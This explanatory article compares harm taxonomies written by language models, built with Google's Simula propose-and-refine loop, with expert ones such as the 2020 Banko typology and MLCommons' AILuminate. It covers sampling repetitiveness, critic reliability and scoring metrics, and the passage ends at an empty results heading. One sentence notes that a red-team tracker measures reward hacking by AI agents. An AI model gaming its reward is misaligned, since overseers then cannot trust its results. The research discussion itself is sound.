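# Harm taxonomies written by language models and how they compare with expert ones

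## Harm taxonomies and how experts build them

A harm taxonomy is a tree of categories of harmful content or conduct. Broad groups such as hate and harassment are near the top, with specific types such as threats of violence beneath them. Each category is a node, the categories directly under it are its children, and a node with no children is a leaf. Online platforms use these trees to write their rules, and AI developers use them to decide what to test a model for and what to block.

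Experts have long written harm taxonomies by hand, drawing on law, company policy, research and experience. Language models can now write them too. In *Reasoning-Driven Synthetic Data Generation and Evaluation* (2026), Davidson, Seguin and colleagues had a model write a tree of harmful online content and compared it with the typology that Banko, MacKeen and Ray published in *A Unified Typology of Harmful Content* (2020). Because the 2020 typology is the standard for judging the model's work, the value of a match depends partly on how Banko, MacKeen and Ray built it.

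### What the trees are for

On a social platform, the harm taxonomy is in effect the rule book. Content moderation means checking users' posts against the law and the platform's own policies, which a trust and safety team usually writes and enforces. Banko and colleagues observed that, without a common standard to copy, platforms have based their rules largely on the abuse users reported, with some requirements from local law enforcement.

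Annotators then use the same categories to label data, and vague definitions can make their labels unreliable. In one experiment that Banko and colleagues cite, annotators who saw Twitter's definition of hate speech were more likely to ban a post than annotators who saw none, but they still hardly agreed with one another. Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, reached 0.3 at best, while reliable data usually requires at least 0.667. A large dataset of toxic comments, with ten annotators per label, reached 0.45. Annotators using an eleven-point definition of racist and sexist attacks agreed far more, scoring 0.84 on a related measure, Cohen's kappa. The tasks and measures differ, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that annotators need criteria as well as category names.

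Red-teamers test a model by trying to make it produce harmful output. They can't try every possible prompt, so they often take a taxonomy and write prompts for each category in it. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark of this sort from MLCommons, a consortium of companies and academic researchers. The benchmark has two sets of 12,000 prompts, one for practice and one for official grading, with 1,000 prompts in each set for each of 12 categories. A harm with no category gets no prompts of its own. *The Responsible Foundation Model Development Cheatsheet* (2024) describes such benchmarks as top-down and mentions a bottom-up alternative in which red-teamers make up their own categories and researchers standardise them afterwards.

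A safety classifier, or guard model, labels prompts, responses or posts as harmful or not. Its developers train it on examples sorted by a taxonomy. Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, describe the classifier behind OpenAI's moderation service. Its taxonomy has five top-level categories: sexual content, hateful content, violence, self-harm and harassment. The first three have subcategories graded by severity. Under hateful content, for example, a neutral reference to a group is acceptable, a derogatory stereotype is not, and a call for violence falls in the most severe grade. The team found that subcategories can greatly reduce disagreement during labelling, and that public datasets were hard to reuse, partly because their labels followed different taxonomies.

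A shortage of training data can also force changes to a taxonomy. The classifier in *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) merges AILuminate's 12 categories into seven, two of which it extends, so that every class has enough training examples. The merger loses detail, but each of the seven classes still maps back to known AILuminate codes, so the results can be compared with those of other systems, which would not be possible with a home-made list.

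### The 2020 typology of harmful content

Banko and colleagues worked at Sentropy Technologies, and they wrote for moderators and for the people who build moderation software. Their method was grounded theory, a qualitative approach in which researchers draw categories out of their material instead of fixing them beforehand. The material came from four places:

- the public content policies of Discord, Facebook, Pinterest, Reddit, Twitter and YouTube
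- the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations human rights treaty
- proposals from civil society, including the Women's Media Center, the Internet and Jurisdiction Policy Network and the researcher Susan Benesch
- guidance from people who study the physical and psychological effects of abuse, including the American Association of Suicidology and the Conflict Tactics Scale, a research instrument for measuring violence in relationships

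All six platforms are American companies, so the typology leans towards harms that such companies had already encountered and written rules about by 2020. It was unlikely to include a harm that no platform had yet named.

The taxonomy follows four principles. It keeps subjective adjectives out of its core definitions because annotators interpret words like "toxic" and "hateful" differently. It favors narrow classes over broad ones because a single label like "bullying" explains little when it can cover identity-based hate, ordinary insults, threats and sexual language. Where possible, it also separates content with different targets, so sexual remarks to a person are in a different class from advertisements for sexual services. Content with no clear target, which is often the case for misinformation, is sorted by topic.

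The remaining principle is to separate content that calls for different responses from moderators. Most countries ban child sexual abuse material outright and require platforms to report it, whereas an insult that uses a sexual term is unlikely to have legal consequences, so the two need separate classes even though both are sexual. A platform may likewise ban attacks on protected groups but permit mild insults unrelated to identity. Some of the tree's divisions therefore reflect moderators' duties and policies at least as much as differences in content.

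Within each type the authors also marked what counts as severe, so that moderators can find urgent cases quickly. They weighed six things:

- whether the language expresses direct intent or only a passive wish
- whether the threat is immediate
- how grave the consequences are, with death and lasting trauma always severe
- whether the target belongs to a historically marginalised group
- whether the content violates privacy or consent
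- whether it breaks the law

Doxing and the promotion of eating disorders are always severe under these criteria, and insults never are. Threats of violence can be severe, such as a credible threat of lasting injury, or mild, such as a threat to slap someone. Scheuerman, Jiang and colleagues (2021) later devoted a separate framework to severity in *A Framework of Severity for Harmful Content Online*, arguing that researchers and moderators had been ranking harms without saying so.

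The finished typology has four groups and 13 types:

- Hate and Harassment: Doxing, Identity Attack, Identity Misrepresentation, Insult, Sexual Aggression, Threat of Violence
- Self-Inflicted Harm: Eating Disorder Promotion, Self-Harm
- Ideological Harm: Extremism, Terrorism and Organized Crime; Misinformation
- Exploitation: Adult Sexual Services, Child Sexual Abuse Material, Scams

The tree is short, and most of the typology's detail is in its definitions. For example, it defines doxing as an attempt to harm someone by releasing personally identifiable information about them to the public. It then lists what nobody should share without the person's consent: physical and virtual locations, such as a home or IP address; private contact details; identification numbers; digital identities, including chat accounts and passwords; financial details; and criminal and medical histories. It excludes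 a place of work or education that is already in the public domain, and an email address that the person has put on a personal homepage. It also doesn't count people sharing their own private information as doxing.

Such non-examples do a lot to define a type's boundary. Identity Attack covers attacks on people who practise a religion but not on the religion itself, and it excludes slurs that members of a group reclaim for their own use. Self-Harm excludes recollections of acts at least 12 months in the past, provided they do not promote self-harm. Two moderation teams could both have a node called "self-harm" and still treat the same post differently if only one had this time limit.

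The types can also overlap. A threat to shoot someone that includes a racial slur is both an Identity Attack and a Threat of Violence, while a threat to shoot up a school is only a Threat of Violence. Banko and colleagues state that they did not define their classes as mutually exclusive and that a hierarchical arrangement is not always possible. White supremacist extremism, the one subtype they single out, overlaps with Identity Attack. They treat it separately because it has its own ideologies and coded language, and because such posts often focus more on the writer's identity than on the victim's. They do separate some types strictly. For example, an insult that uses an identity-based slur is classed as an Identity Attack, not an Insult. The tree doesn't show where one type ends and the next begins, so a reader has to consult the text under each node.

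The 2020 paper contains no experiment on whether these definitions improve agreement among annotators. The authors planned to report later on how the definitions affect datasets and models. So the case for the typology rests on its broad range of sources and its careful criteria.

### Grounded and conceptual taxonomies

Davidson and colleagues distinguish grounded taxonomies from conceptual ones. Grounded taxonomies include the periodic table, the classification of animals into phyla and classes, and the standard classification of minerals. Scientists revise these taxonomies as evidence comes in, and a recent accepted version is a reasonable proxy for the truth. If a model adds an element that chemists do not recognise, it is almost certainly wrong.

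Taxonomies of harmful content are conceptual, like those of logical fallacies and language model risks. Competent people divide these fields differently, and even their terms vary between publications. If a model proposes a type of harm that is missing from the 2020 typology, it may be an error, but it may equally be a real harm that the experts missed or included under another type. The experts used grounded theory to build the 2020 typology, but despite the method's name, the result is a conceptual taxonomy rather than a grounded one. The difference between the two kinds is one of degree. Parts of a harm taxonomy have a firm basis in law, above all child sexual abuse material, and even mineralogists had to choose which properties to sort by.

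Expert taxonomies can differ widely in the harms they include. In 2022 Laura Weidinger and colleagues published a taxonomy of language model risks, which Davidson and colleagues also used as a reference. Its six areas are discrimination, hate speech and exclusion; information hazards; misinformation; malicious use; harms from the way people interact with the system; and environmental, social and economic harms. It also separates observed risks from anticipated ones. Both this taxonomy and the 2020 typology include hate and misinformation. The typology classifies posts, so it does not cover environmental damage from language models. It does include eating disorder promotion, which has no top-level area in the 2022 taxonomy.

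This taxonomy also changed over time. Ai2's *Risks & Harms Taxonomy Resources for Foundation Models*, a list of 26 taxonomies and similar resources, includes a 2021 predecessor and a 2023 successor. All three versions have six top-level groups, but by 2023 the top level no longer included "information hazards" and "human-computer interaction harms", and it had gained "information and society harms" and "human autonomy and integrity harms".

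The MLCommons list has a more practical purpose, which is to test chatbots. Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons*, describe how a small group wrote the first version over ten weeks, with comments from a larger working group at weekly meetings. The small group interviewed 12 civil society experts and reviewed more than 25 existing taxonomies, more than 50 safety datasets, more than 50 research and policy papers and at least ten sets of industry guidelines. They refined the definitions by writing test prompts and checking which category each one fit. The first version had 13 categories, seven of which had tests.

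Unlike the 2020 typology, this one was meant to have mutually exclusive categories, with rules for cases that could fit more than one. Violence against oneself goes under suicide and self-harm, not violent crimes. Help with creating a chemical weapon counts as an indiscriminate-weapons hazard, while encouragement to use one counts as a violent crime. The authors were already considering tags that would let one test item belong to several categories.

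Version 1.0, which Ghosh and colleagues describe, has 12 categories, because elections moved into a broader category of specialised advice. It sorts them into physical, nonphysical and contextual hazards. The contextual group contains only sexual content and specialised advice, and testers can switch off either category if it does not matter for their product. For each category, the standard describes acceptable and unacceptable responses. For instance, a chatbot may describe a violent crime but may not enable, encourage or endorse one. Each prompt has a single category, but annotators need only decide whether the response is unacceptable under any of the 12, so in practice the boundaries matter more for organising prompts than for judging responses. Version 1.1 added French in February 2025, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities*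 (2025).

MLCommons speaks of "hazards" where others say "harms". A hazard is a possible source of harm, and harm is the damage that follows. The hazard list therefore classifies what a chatbot writes, with no estimate of how likely the text is to hurt anyone. The 2020 typology also classifies text, though text from users. The published definitions of the two lists send the same material to quite different places:

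| Material | 2020 typology | AILuminate v1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger's private home address | Doxing | Privacy |
| Instructions for unhealthy weight loss | Eating Disorder Promotion | Suicide and Self-Harm |
| A lottery scam | Scams | Nonviolent Crimes |
| A conspiracy theory that names no person or group | Misinformation | No category of its own |
| Instructions for making nerve gas | No type of its own | Indiscriminate Weapons |
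| Accurate medical advice without a disclaimer | No type | Specialized Advice |

Neither list is wrong about any of these. Platforms in 2020 had to deal with rumours that spread among users, while unqualified medical advice becomes a pressing category once millions of people can ask a chatbot about their symptoms.

The number of categories varies as much as their content. For online harms alone, a World Economic Forum typology described in eTrade for all's *How can we prevent online harm without a common language for it?* has six categories, while the Integrity Institute's *All Harms* lists 47. For AI models, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which had reports on models released as late as November 2026, groups its red-team tests under nine risk areas. It also measures reward hacking by AI agents, which doesn't appear in a typology of what people post.

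### Why give the work to a model

Building a harm taxonomy takes a lot of expert time. The ten weeks of drafting, the interviews and the weekly meetings at MLCommons produced one taxonomy, for English text, and the experts who wrote it warned that it would need frequent updating to stay useful. Davidson and colleagues describe manual expert review of taxonomies as slow, expensive and often hard to obtain. A language model can draft a taxonomy in a series of automated calls and redraft it when the description changes.

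The field also moves quickly. The MIT AI Risk Repository collects published risk frameworks. Its *Repository Update* (2025) added nine frameworks and about 200 risk categories in December 2025, bringing the total to more than 1,700 coded risks. A small team would have to read a great deal to keep its own taxonomy current.

Existing taxonomies also often fit a new purpose badly. Vidgen and colleagues reviewed more than two dozen and still wrote a new one, because none matched the scope of their benchmark. Markov and colleagues point out that what counts as undesired content depends on the use, the users and the region, so a threat that breaks the rules in a chat may be acceptable in a novel. A children's tutoring service and a tool for crime writers need different taxonomies, and few organisations that run services of that size could assemble a panel of experts to write one.

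Another reason is that exposure to the material can harm people. Banko and colleagues expected AI to reduce the trauma and cost of moderation that relies purely on people. In *Handling and Presenting Harmful Text*, Derczynski, Kirk and colleagues say that harmful text can hurt those who handle or label it. The reduction in exposure is probably smaller for writing a taxonomy than for moderating posts, since much of the reading consists of policies and reports. It is still not negligible, because the MLCommons group refined its categories by writing and reviewing prompts about subjects such as child sexual exploitation and suicide.

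## How a language model builds a taxonomy level by level

Davidson and colleagues produced their tree of harmful content with Simula, a Google system that writes synthetic data for training and testing other models. When a model writes examples one after another, they tend to cluster around the most common cases. To avoid this, Simula maps the subject as one or more trees before writing any data, then samples categories from them. The comparison with the 2020 typology covers only the trees.

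The simplest way to get a taxonomy from a model is zero-shot prompting, which means asking for it directly, without examples or repeated rounds of proposals and criticism. Simula instead builds the tree one level at a time, making several model calls for each category. Davidson and Harkous (2026) call this a "propose-and-refine" loop in *Designing synthetic datasets for the real world*.

### Splitting the request into factors

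The user gives a description of the data, a sample of existing data, or both, and chooses how deep the trees should go. The model starts by listing factors, the separate ways items can differ. In the Simula paper's running example, a collection of cat stories, the factors might be the type of cat, the story format and the intended audience. For harmful posts on a social platform, they might be the kind of harm, the target and the medium. The model or a person can accept or reject each factor, and each accepted factor becomes the root of its own tree.

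Using separate trees for kinds of harm, targets and media keeps a taxonomy compact. With 20 kinds of harm, 10 targets and 5 media, the trees have 35 leaves in total, which can be combined in 1,000 ways. A single tree would need a leaf for every combination worth covering.

The drawback is that factors overlap. For example, the 2020 typology separates sexual remarks from sexual advertisements partly by target. A model that has already put targets in a separate tree is less likely to make that distinction in its harm tree. If it doesn't, a comparison of the harm tree alone would count the distinction as missing, even though the full set of trees contains it.

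### Expanding each level

The model expands each tree breadth-first, which means that it finishes every category at one level before starting on the next. In short pseudocode:

```
factors = model.propose_factors(request)
for each factor:
    level = [root node]
    plan  = "expand from the request and the factor"
    for depth = 1 to D:
        next_level = []
        for each node in level:
            context = request + ancestors + siblings
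            pool = []
            repeat N times:
                pool += model.propose_children(node, context, plan)
            children = model.criticise(context, pool)
            attach children to node
            next_level += children
        if depth < D:
            plan = model.write_plan(request, next_level)
        level = next_level
```

Each expansion begins with the proposal step. The prompt contains the user's request, the node's ancestors, its siblings and the current plan. The ancestors clarify what the node's name means, since "recruitment" means something different under terrorism than under job scams. The siblings show what is already covered elsewhere. The model answers the prompt N times, and Simula pools the N lists of proposals.

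Davidson and colleagues call this step "Best-of-N", which can be misleading because the phrase usually means generating N answers and keeping the best one. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026), a later study by Simula's lead author, uses the phrase in that usual sense. Simula instead pools all the answers, so seven calls that return five children each give up to 35 candidates rather than five. Pooling suits the purpose of the step, which is to catch unusual categories that appear in only one or two of the lists.

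The critic step is a separate call to the same model. The model receives the context and the pool, and is instructed to fill gaps, drop categories that do not belong and make vague ones more specific. It can add, remove, merge or edit nodes, and the nodes it returns become the node's children. A step like this is necessary because pooling alone removes only exact duplicates, so it would keep both "romance scams" and "dating scams".

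Once a level is complete, the model can write a plan for the next one, a step Davidson and colleagues describe as optional. Without a plan, one call might divide scams into three broad families while another divides threats into twenty narrow types. Every proposal prompt at the next level includes the plan, which is meant to keep the degree of detail similar throughout. The plan also lets the expansions run in parallel, since they no longer depend on one another.

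The algorithm has two weak points. No step compares the children of different parents, so sextortion could appear under both scams and sexual aggression. The planning call receives all the new nodes, but it only writes guidance for the next level. The loop also never returns to a finished level, so if a category is missing from level one, everything that belongs under it is missing too, unless it appears under another parent.

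### One branch worked by hand

The branch below is an illustration, not output from Simula. Suppose that the factor is the kind of harm, that the node is "Scams" and that its parent is "Exploitation". Its siblings are "Adult sexual services" and "Child sexual abuse material". The plan for this level says to name each child after the trick played on the victim. With N = 3, the proposal calls return:

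- Call 1: phishing, romance scams, investment fraud, lottery scams, fake shops
- Call 2: phishing messages, dating scams, cryptocurrency scams, advance-fee fraud, scams on WhatsApp
- Call 3: phishing, investment scams, fake online shops, tech support scams, spam

That makes 15 proposals, or 14 after removing the repeated "phishing". The critic then works through the pool:

| Proposals in the pool | What the critic does | Resulting child |
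|---|---|---|
| phishing; phishing messages | Merges | Phishing |
| romance scams; dating scams | Merges | Romance scams |
| investment fraud; investment scams; cryptocurrency scams | Merges | Investment scams |
| fake shops; fake online shops | Merges | Fake shops |
| lottery scams; advance-fee fraud | Merges under the broader name | Advance-fee scams |
| tech support scams | Edits, to include fake banks and tax offices | Impersonation scams |
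| scams on WhatsApp | Removes, because the medium is a separate factor | None |
| spam | Removes, because much spam deceives nobody | None |
| No proposal | Adds | Job scams |

"Scams" now has seven children. Cryptocurrency scams are no longer at this level but could return under investment scams if the tree goes one level deeper. Some of the critic's choices are debatable. For example, phishing usually involves impersonation, so another critic might have merged those two children.

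Charity scams are missing because no call proposed them and the critic did not add them. They might appear at the next level, for instance as fake charities under impersonation scams, but the procedure does not guarantee it.

### What a tree costs and what it loses

Suppose every node has five children and the tree has three levels below the root. The model expands the root, its five children and their 25 children, which makes 31 nodes. With N = 7, each expansion takes seven proposal calls and one critic call. Two planning calls, one after each of the first two levels, complete the count:

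31 × 8 + 2 = 250 calls

The tree has 5 + 25 + 125 = 155 nodes below the root. Listing the factors takes one further call, and three such trees would take 750 calls. A fourth level would bring a single tree to 1,251 calls and 780 nodes, so adding a level takes far more calls than adding a few proposals per node. The waiting time grows more slowly than the number of calls. If all the calls that can run in parallel do so, the 250 calls take only eight rounds, with one for proposals and one for criticism at each of the three levels, and one for each of the two plans.

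Losses also compound with depth. If each expansion finds 90% of the children that belong under a node, a three-level tree will contain 0.9³, or 73%, of the leaves that belong in it. At four levels the figure is 66%. Reaching 90% of the leaves at three levels would require each expansion to find about 96.5% of the children. Davidson and colleagues recognise that more levels give finer control over the data but also more opportunities to miss a branch. Missing a top-level category removes 31 nodes from the tree, compared with one for a missing leaf.

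The calculation assumes a definite set of subcategories to find, but a conceptual taxonomy has no such set, so the 73% is best read as an illustration of how errors accumulate.

Repeated proposals are meant to push up the rate at each expansion. If one call names a particular child with probability p, and the calls are independent, then at least one of N calls names it with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. The formula gives these chances:

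| Chance per call (p) | N = 1 | N = 3 | N = 7 | N = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 88% | 99% | Over 99.9% |
| 20% | 20% | 49% | 79% | 99% |
| 5% | 5% | 14% | 30% | 64% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Seven calls will almost certainly find a child category that appears in half of all lists. They will probably miss one that appears in one list out of twenty, and no number of calls will find one that the model never proposes. The benefit of the proposal step therefore depends on how many of the missing categories the model proposes moderately often and how many it almost never proposes.

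### How much repeated samples differ

Calls with the same prompt are statistically independent because no call receives another's output. But if the model puts nearly all its probability on a few familiar answers, each call is very likely to return those answers and very unlikely to return any others, so extra calls mostly repeat the same list. The temperature setting controls how random the output is, and when it is near zero, many calls also produce little more than one call would.

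Several studies have found that language models give very repetitive responses. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) had 25 models answer 100 open-ended queries 50 times each. They converted each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured the similarity between embeddings on a scale where identical responses score 1. For 79% of the combinations of model and query, the average similarity among the 50 responses was above 0.8. Randomly paired responses from the whole collection scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Responses from different models were also similar, with averages from 0.71 to 0.82.

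Shorter outputs show the same tendency. *CreativityNeuro* (2026) reports that on a divergent-thinking test, a model's ten most frequent words made up 25.5% of its output on average. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026), an analysis of 1.1 million poems by 16 models, found that the models relied too much on a small stock of words, opening phrases and rhymes.

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue that the 0.8 figure exaggerates the problem. Two answers to one prompt share a topic, a format and much of their vocabulary, so they will look similar even if their ideas differ. Using responses from the original study, Schaeffer and colleagues found that pairs of answers with different ideas for the same prompt had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of these pairs passed the 0.8 threshold. The original same-prompt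 pairs passed it about two to three times as often, so some repetition remained after accounting for this baseline.

Their reanalysis of one prompt, which asks for a metaphor about time, is more useful for judging Simula. Of 750 responses from 15 newer models, 80.5% compared time to a river, but the responses contained 37 different comparisons in total, most of them rare. The proposal step needs this pattern, in which one answer dominates but more sampling could bring up many others.

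Much of that tail came from responses that offered several metaphors, and 26 of the 37 comparisons never appeared in a response that gave only one. A proposal call in Simula also asks for a list, which should help it find rare categories. The metaphor result suggests that asking each call for a longer list might find more of them than raising N, though nobody appears to have tested this on taxonomies.

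Another easy option is to reword the prompt between calls. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings, such as asking for an original metaphor that avoids clichés. The responses became more varied by embedding measures, and the most common idea became less dominant. But the effective number of ideas, a count that gives rare ideas less weight, rose only from 3.34 to at most 3.99, a change too small to distinguish from chance. More varied wording would help Simula little, because the critic merges different names for the same category.

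Metaphors and poems are also harsh tests for repetition, because a good poem should avoid the obvious. A taxonomy of scams must include phishing, so it is fine if seven lists all begin with it. Repetition is a problem only if it crowds out the less obvious categories.

Factual questions with several documented answers are a closer match. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tested how many of the recorded accounts a model recalls when sources disagree. The best single configuration gave every account for 52.4% of questions. Choosing the best response to each question from 32 configurations raised this to 81.2%, and the last nine added nothing. No configuration gave every account for the other 206 questions, and the missing accounts were mostly the less common ones. The experiment did not merge the lists from different responses, so a Simula-style pool might have done better. Even so, it shows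 that more attempts stop helping well before the answers are complete.

The pool also limits any later step that only selects from it. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) illustrates this with ambiguous database questions, each of which has several valid readings. Four methods for choosing a varied subset from a pool recovered only 51% to 53% of the readings that their pools contained. Simula's critic can in principle avoid this limit, because it can add categories that no proposal call named. Whether it does in practice depends on how well models notice what is missing.

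### Whether models criticise better than they generate

The critic step relies on the generation-verification gap, the tendency of models to be better at checking an answer than at producing one. To study how this gap arises with facts, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a fictional disease, and tested them throughout training. Every model learned to recognise a correct statement of a fact before it could supply the fact. The models also retained their ability to verify the facts better than their ability to generate them when they were later trained on unrelated material.

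The pattern appears in larger models too. When Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre asked GPT 5.4 for the scores of basketball games from around 2013, it was right 50% of the time. When they gave it a score to check, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the wrong ones. This gap between producing and checking answers was absent at both extremes of coverage. The models could do neither for events with very little coverage, such as lottery draws, and could do both for well-covered events.

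If harm categories behave like these facts, a critic will help most with moderately familiar ones. It will add little on phishing, which the proposal calls will find anyway, or on a new scam that rarely appears in the training data. After learning an updated fact, models also still accepted the old answer as correct, even though they produced the new one, so a critic could approve an outdated category alongside its replacement.

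Placing a category in a conceptual taxonomy partly requires judgement, so evidence from less factual tasks is also relevant. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) found that in creative writing, a model could select better responses than it produced in a single attempt. The advantage grew with the number of responses it chose from, and was larger for an 8-billion-parameter model than for a 4-billion-parameter one. *Critique-Coder* (2025) found no such benefit in programming. A 4-billion-parameter model wrote ten solutions to each problem and criticised each one 64 times, but choosing the solution with the most favourable verdicts did not improve its results.

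Davidson and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model they used for Simula, as a critic of its own exam answers. They asked it separately whether each answer was correct and whether it was incorrect, to offset models' tendency to agree. On high-school questions in English, it accepted 578 answers, of which 94% were correct, and rejected 46, of which 52% were correct. Filtering therefore made the set more accurate overall, but it also removed about 24 correct answers.

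The same trade-off applies to removing nodes. Suppose 80% of the proposals in a pool are sound, and the critic keeps 95% of the sound ones and 30% of the others. The share of sound nodes then rises to

(0.8 × 0.95) / (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.3) = 93%.

If the proposals find 90% of the true children at each level, the critic's mistakes reduce that to 85.5%. After three levels, the taxonomy reaches 62.5% of the leaves instead of 73%. To make up for this, the critic has to add categories that the proposals missed.

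The evidence is weakest for models' ability to add missing categories. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared judging whether an item belongs to a set with listing the whole set. In one test, the models received a list of words and a rule such as "contains a double letter". Their F1 scores, which combine accuracy and coverage (1 is perfect), were 0.60 to 0.77 for judging individual words, depending on model size, but only 0.26 to 0.48 for listing all the words that fit. When models reviewed finished lists, they detected wrongly included items six to seven times as often as omissions. Chen and colleagues also tried sampling many candidates and having the same model verify them, which is close to what Simula does. The resulting lists scored 0.13 to 0.21, no better than lists from a single attempt.

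These results come from models that answered without reasoning first. With reasoning, GPT-5.1 almost closed the gap on tasks with a simple rule. Listing every kind of scam has no such rule, and neither does writing software tests, where reasoning gave mixed results. Davidson and colleagues ran Gemini 2.5 Flash with its reasoning mode off, so the pessimistic findings apply more directly to their experiment than they would to a system built on a reasoning model.

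Models also tend to miss omissions in documents. *AbsenceBench* (2025) found that models were poor at spotting text missing from a document, especially when only a little was missing. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) gave model judges pairs of clinical notes, one intact and one with a single error. The judges gave the flawed note the lower score 79% to 94% of the time when the error added or altered something, but 50% to 63% of the time when it was an omission, where chance is 50%. Different wording and repeated votes did not solve the problem.

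Listing the facts in the consultation transcript first and then checking the note for each one did help, but the better of two such methods caught only 36.9% of the notes with omissions. Simula's critic has no equivalent of the transcript unless the user supplies relevant material, such as platform policies or a sample of real posts. Human reviewers may be a better safeguard, since physicians in a separate study that Fox and colleagues cite caught omissions about as often as other errors.

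The critic can fill a gap without detecting it, by continuing the list. Elsewhere in Simula, Davidson and colleagues do something similar on purpose. They observed that prompts written independently from the same requirements become increasingly alike, so for large datasets the system can show the model its earlier attempts and ask for something different. In the proposal step, however, the N calls are independent of one another, and only the critic call includes the earlier proposals. If each proposal call received the previous lists and had to extend them, the same number of calls might find more rare categories, though they would have to run one after another.

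### What the comparison with zero-shot leaves open

Davidson and colleagues compared the full loop with a zero-shot request but tested no intermediate versions. On the 2020 typology, the loop matched about 75% of the expert categories, compared with 59% for the zero-shot request. The loop makes many more model calls, works on one node at a time, pools and criticises its proposals, and may plan each level. Any of these differences could account for most of the improvement.

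The paper does not measure how much each step contributes to the quality of a taxonomy. It includes experiments that remove parts of Simula one at a time, but these cover the later stages that turn categories into data, and the taxonomies stay the same throughout. Its tests of the critic use exam and maths answers. The statement of author contributions lists repeated proposals and criticism as optimisations of the taxonomy algorithm, which implies that a simpler version existed, but the paper reports no results for it.

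Researchers could test the steps separately without much difficulty by running the loop with N = 1, then without the critic, then without the plan. They could also spend the same number of calls on zero-shot requests and merge the resulting trees. If the merged trees did as well as Simula's, the benefit would come from the extra sampling rather than the level-by-level procedure.

Outsiders cannot repeat the original experiment exactly because Davidson and colleagues did not publish N, the depth of the harm tree, or the prompts. They say they did not tune the prompts for each taxonomy, so they regard their scores as probable lower bounds. The values used above (N = 7, five children and three levels) are examples, so it is unknown how much computation the actual harm tree required.

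The documentation for OpenSimula, a reimplementation with no connection to Google, suggests two to four proposals per node and a depth of two or three for prototypes. Early versions made hundreds of calls in sequence and could take tens of minutes, so the developers added limits. By default, the software keeps at most eight children per node and expands at most 16 nodes at each level. In the five-child example, the 16-node limit would leave nine of the 25 second-level nodes without children, so the tree would lose 45 of its 125 leaves regardless of the quality of the proposals.

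## Completeness, soundness, novelty and coverage

The 75% match with the 2020 typology, compared with 59% for the zero-shot request, is a completeness score. Completeness is one of four measures in the Simula comparison. A judge model labels every node in the expert and synthetic taxonomies, and each measure is a ratio between the numbers of nodes with particular labels. The results depend a good deal on how the judge labels awkward cases, such as a synthetic category that covers only part of an expert one.

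### The four labels

Davidson and colleagues call the judge a critic model, although its task is separate from that of the critic that edits proposals while the tree grows. It gives each node one of four labels:

- good and overlapping, if the node is well defined, relevant to its parent and properly placed, and the other taxonomy has a node for the same concept
- good and exclusive, if the node is just as good but the other taxonomy has no node for the concept
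- redundant, if another node in the same taxonomy represents the same concept
- bad, if the node is irrelevant, poorly defined, misplaced or otherwise unsuitable

The names do not have to match, so "publishing someone's private details" can overlap with "Doxing". The judge also labels the experts' nodes, and any it labels redundant or bad no longer count as categories the model should have found.

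These definitions leave some cases open. If a tree contains both "romance scams" and "dating scams", each duplicates the other, so on a literal reading both are redundant and neither counts as a good node. A sensible judge would presumably keep one. A model can also lose soundness for a misplaced node and still get credit for completeness. If the experts list stalking under harassment and the model lists it under fraud, the model's node is bad because it is in the wrong place, but the expert node still has an equivalent in the model's tree.

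### The four measures

The formulas are:

Completeness = good and overlapping expert nodes / all good expert nodes

Soundness = all good synthetic nodes / all synthetic nodes

Novelty = good and exclusive synthetic nodes / all good expert nodes

Total coverage = completeness + novelty

Davidson and colleagues compare completeness to recall and soundness to precision, the standard measures for search results. The comparison with precision is loose, because precision would count only nodes that match the expert tree as correct, whereas soundness also accepts good nodes that the experts do not have. This suits a conceptual taxonomy, but it means that soundness measures what the judge finds acceptable, with little direct influence from the expert tree.

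Novelty is the number of good new categories in the synthetic tree divided by the number of good categories in the expert tree, so it has no upper limit. A novelty of 0.5 means one good new category for every two good expert ones, not that half of the synthetic tree is new.

### A worked example

The two small trees below, invented for illustration, classify harms in an online game. Each has a harassment branch and a fraud branch.

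| Expert node | Label | Synthetic node | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | Good, overlapping | Abuse of players | Good, overlapping |
| Insults | Good, overlapping | Insults | Good, overlapping |
| Name-calling | Redundant | Verbal insults | Redundant |
| Threats | Good, overlapping | Threats | Good, overlapping |
| Stalking | Good, exclusive | None | |
| None | | Hate speech | Good, exclusive |
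| Fraud | Good, overlapping | Fraud | Good, overlapping |
| Account theft | Good, overlapping | Stolen accounts | Good, overlapping |
| Fake item sales | Good, exclusive | None | |
| None | | Rigged betting | Good, exclusive |
| None | | Fake giveaways | Good, exclusive |
| None | | Slow servers | Bad |

The expert tree has eight nodes, seven of them good. The synthetic tree has ten nodes, eight of them good. The scores are:

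Completeness = 5/7 = 0.714

Soundness = 8/10 = 0.800

Novelty = 3/7 = 0.429

Total coverage = 8/7 = 1.143

Total coverage is above 1 even though the model missed stalking and fake item sales, because three new categories outnumber the two missing ones. A team that replaced the expert taxonomy with the synthetic one because of that score would stop checking for those two harms.

The example assumes that the judge keeps one node from each pair of duplicates. The trees are so small that if the judge instead labelled both "Insults" and its duplicate redundant in each tree, completeness would fall to 4/6 (0.667) and soundness to 0.700, while novelty would rise to 0.500.

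### Results on six taxonomies

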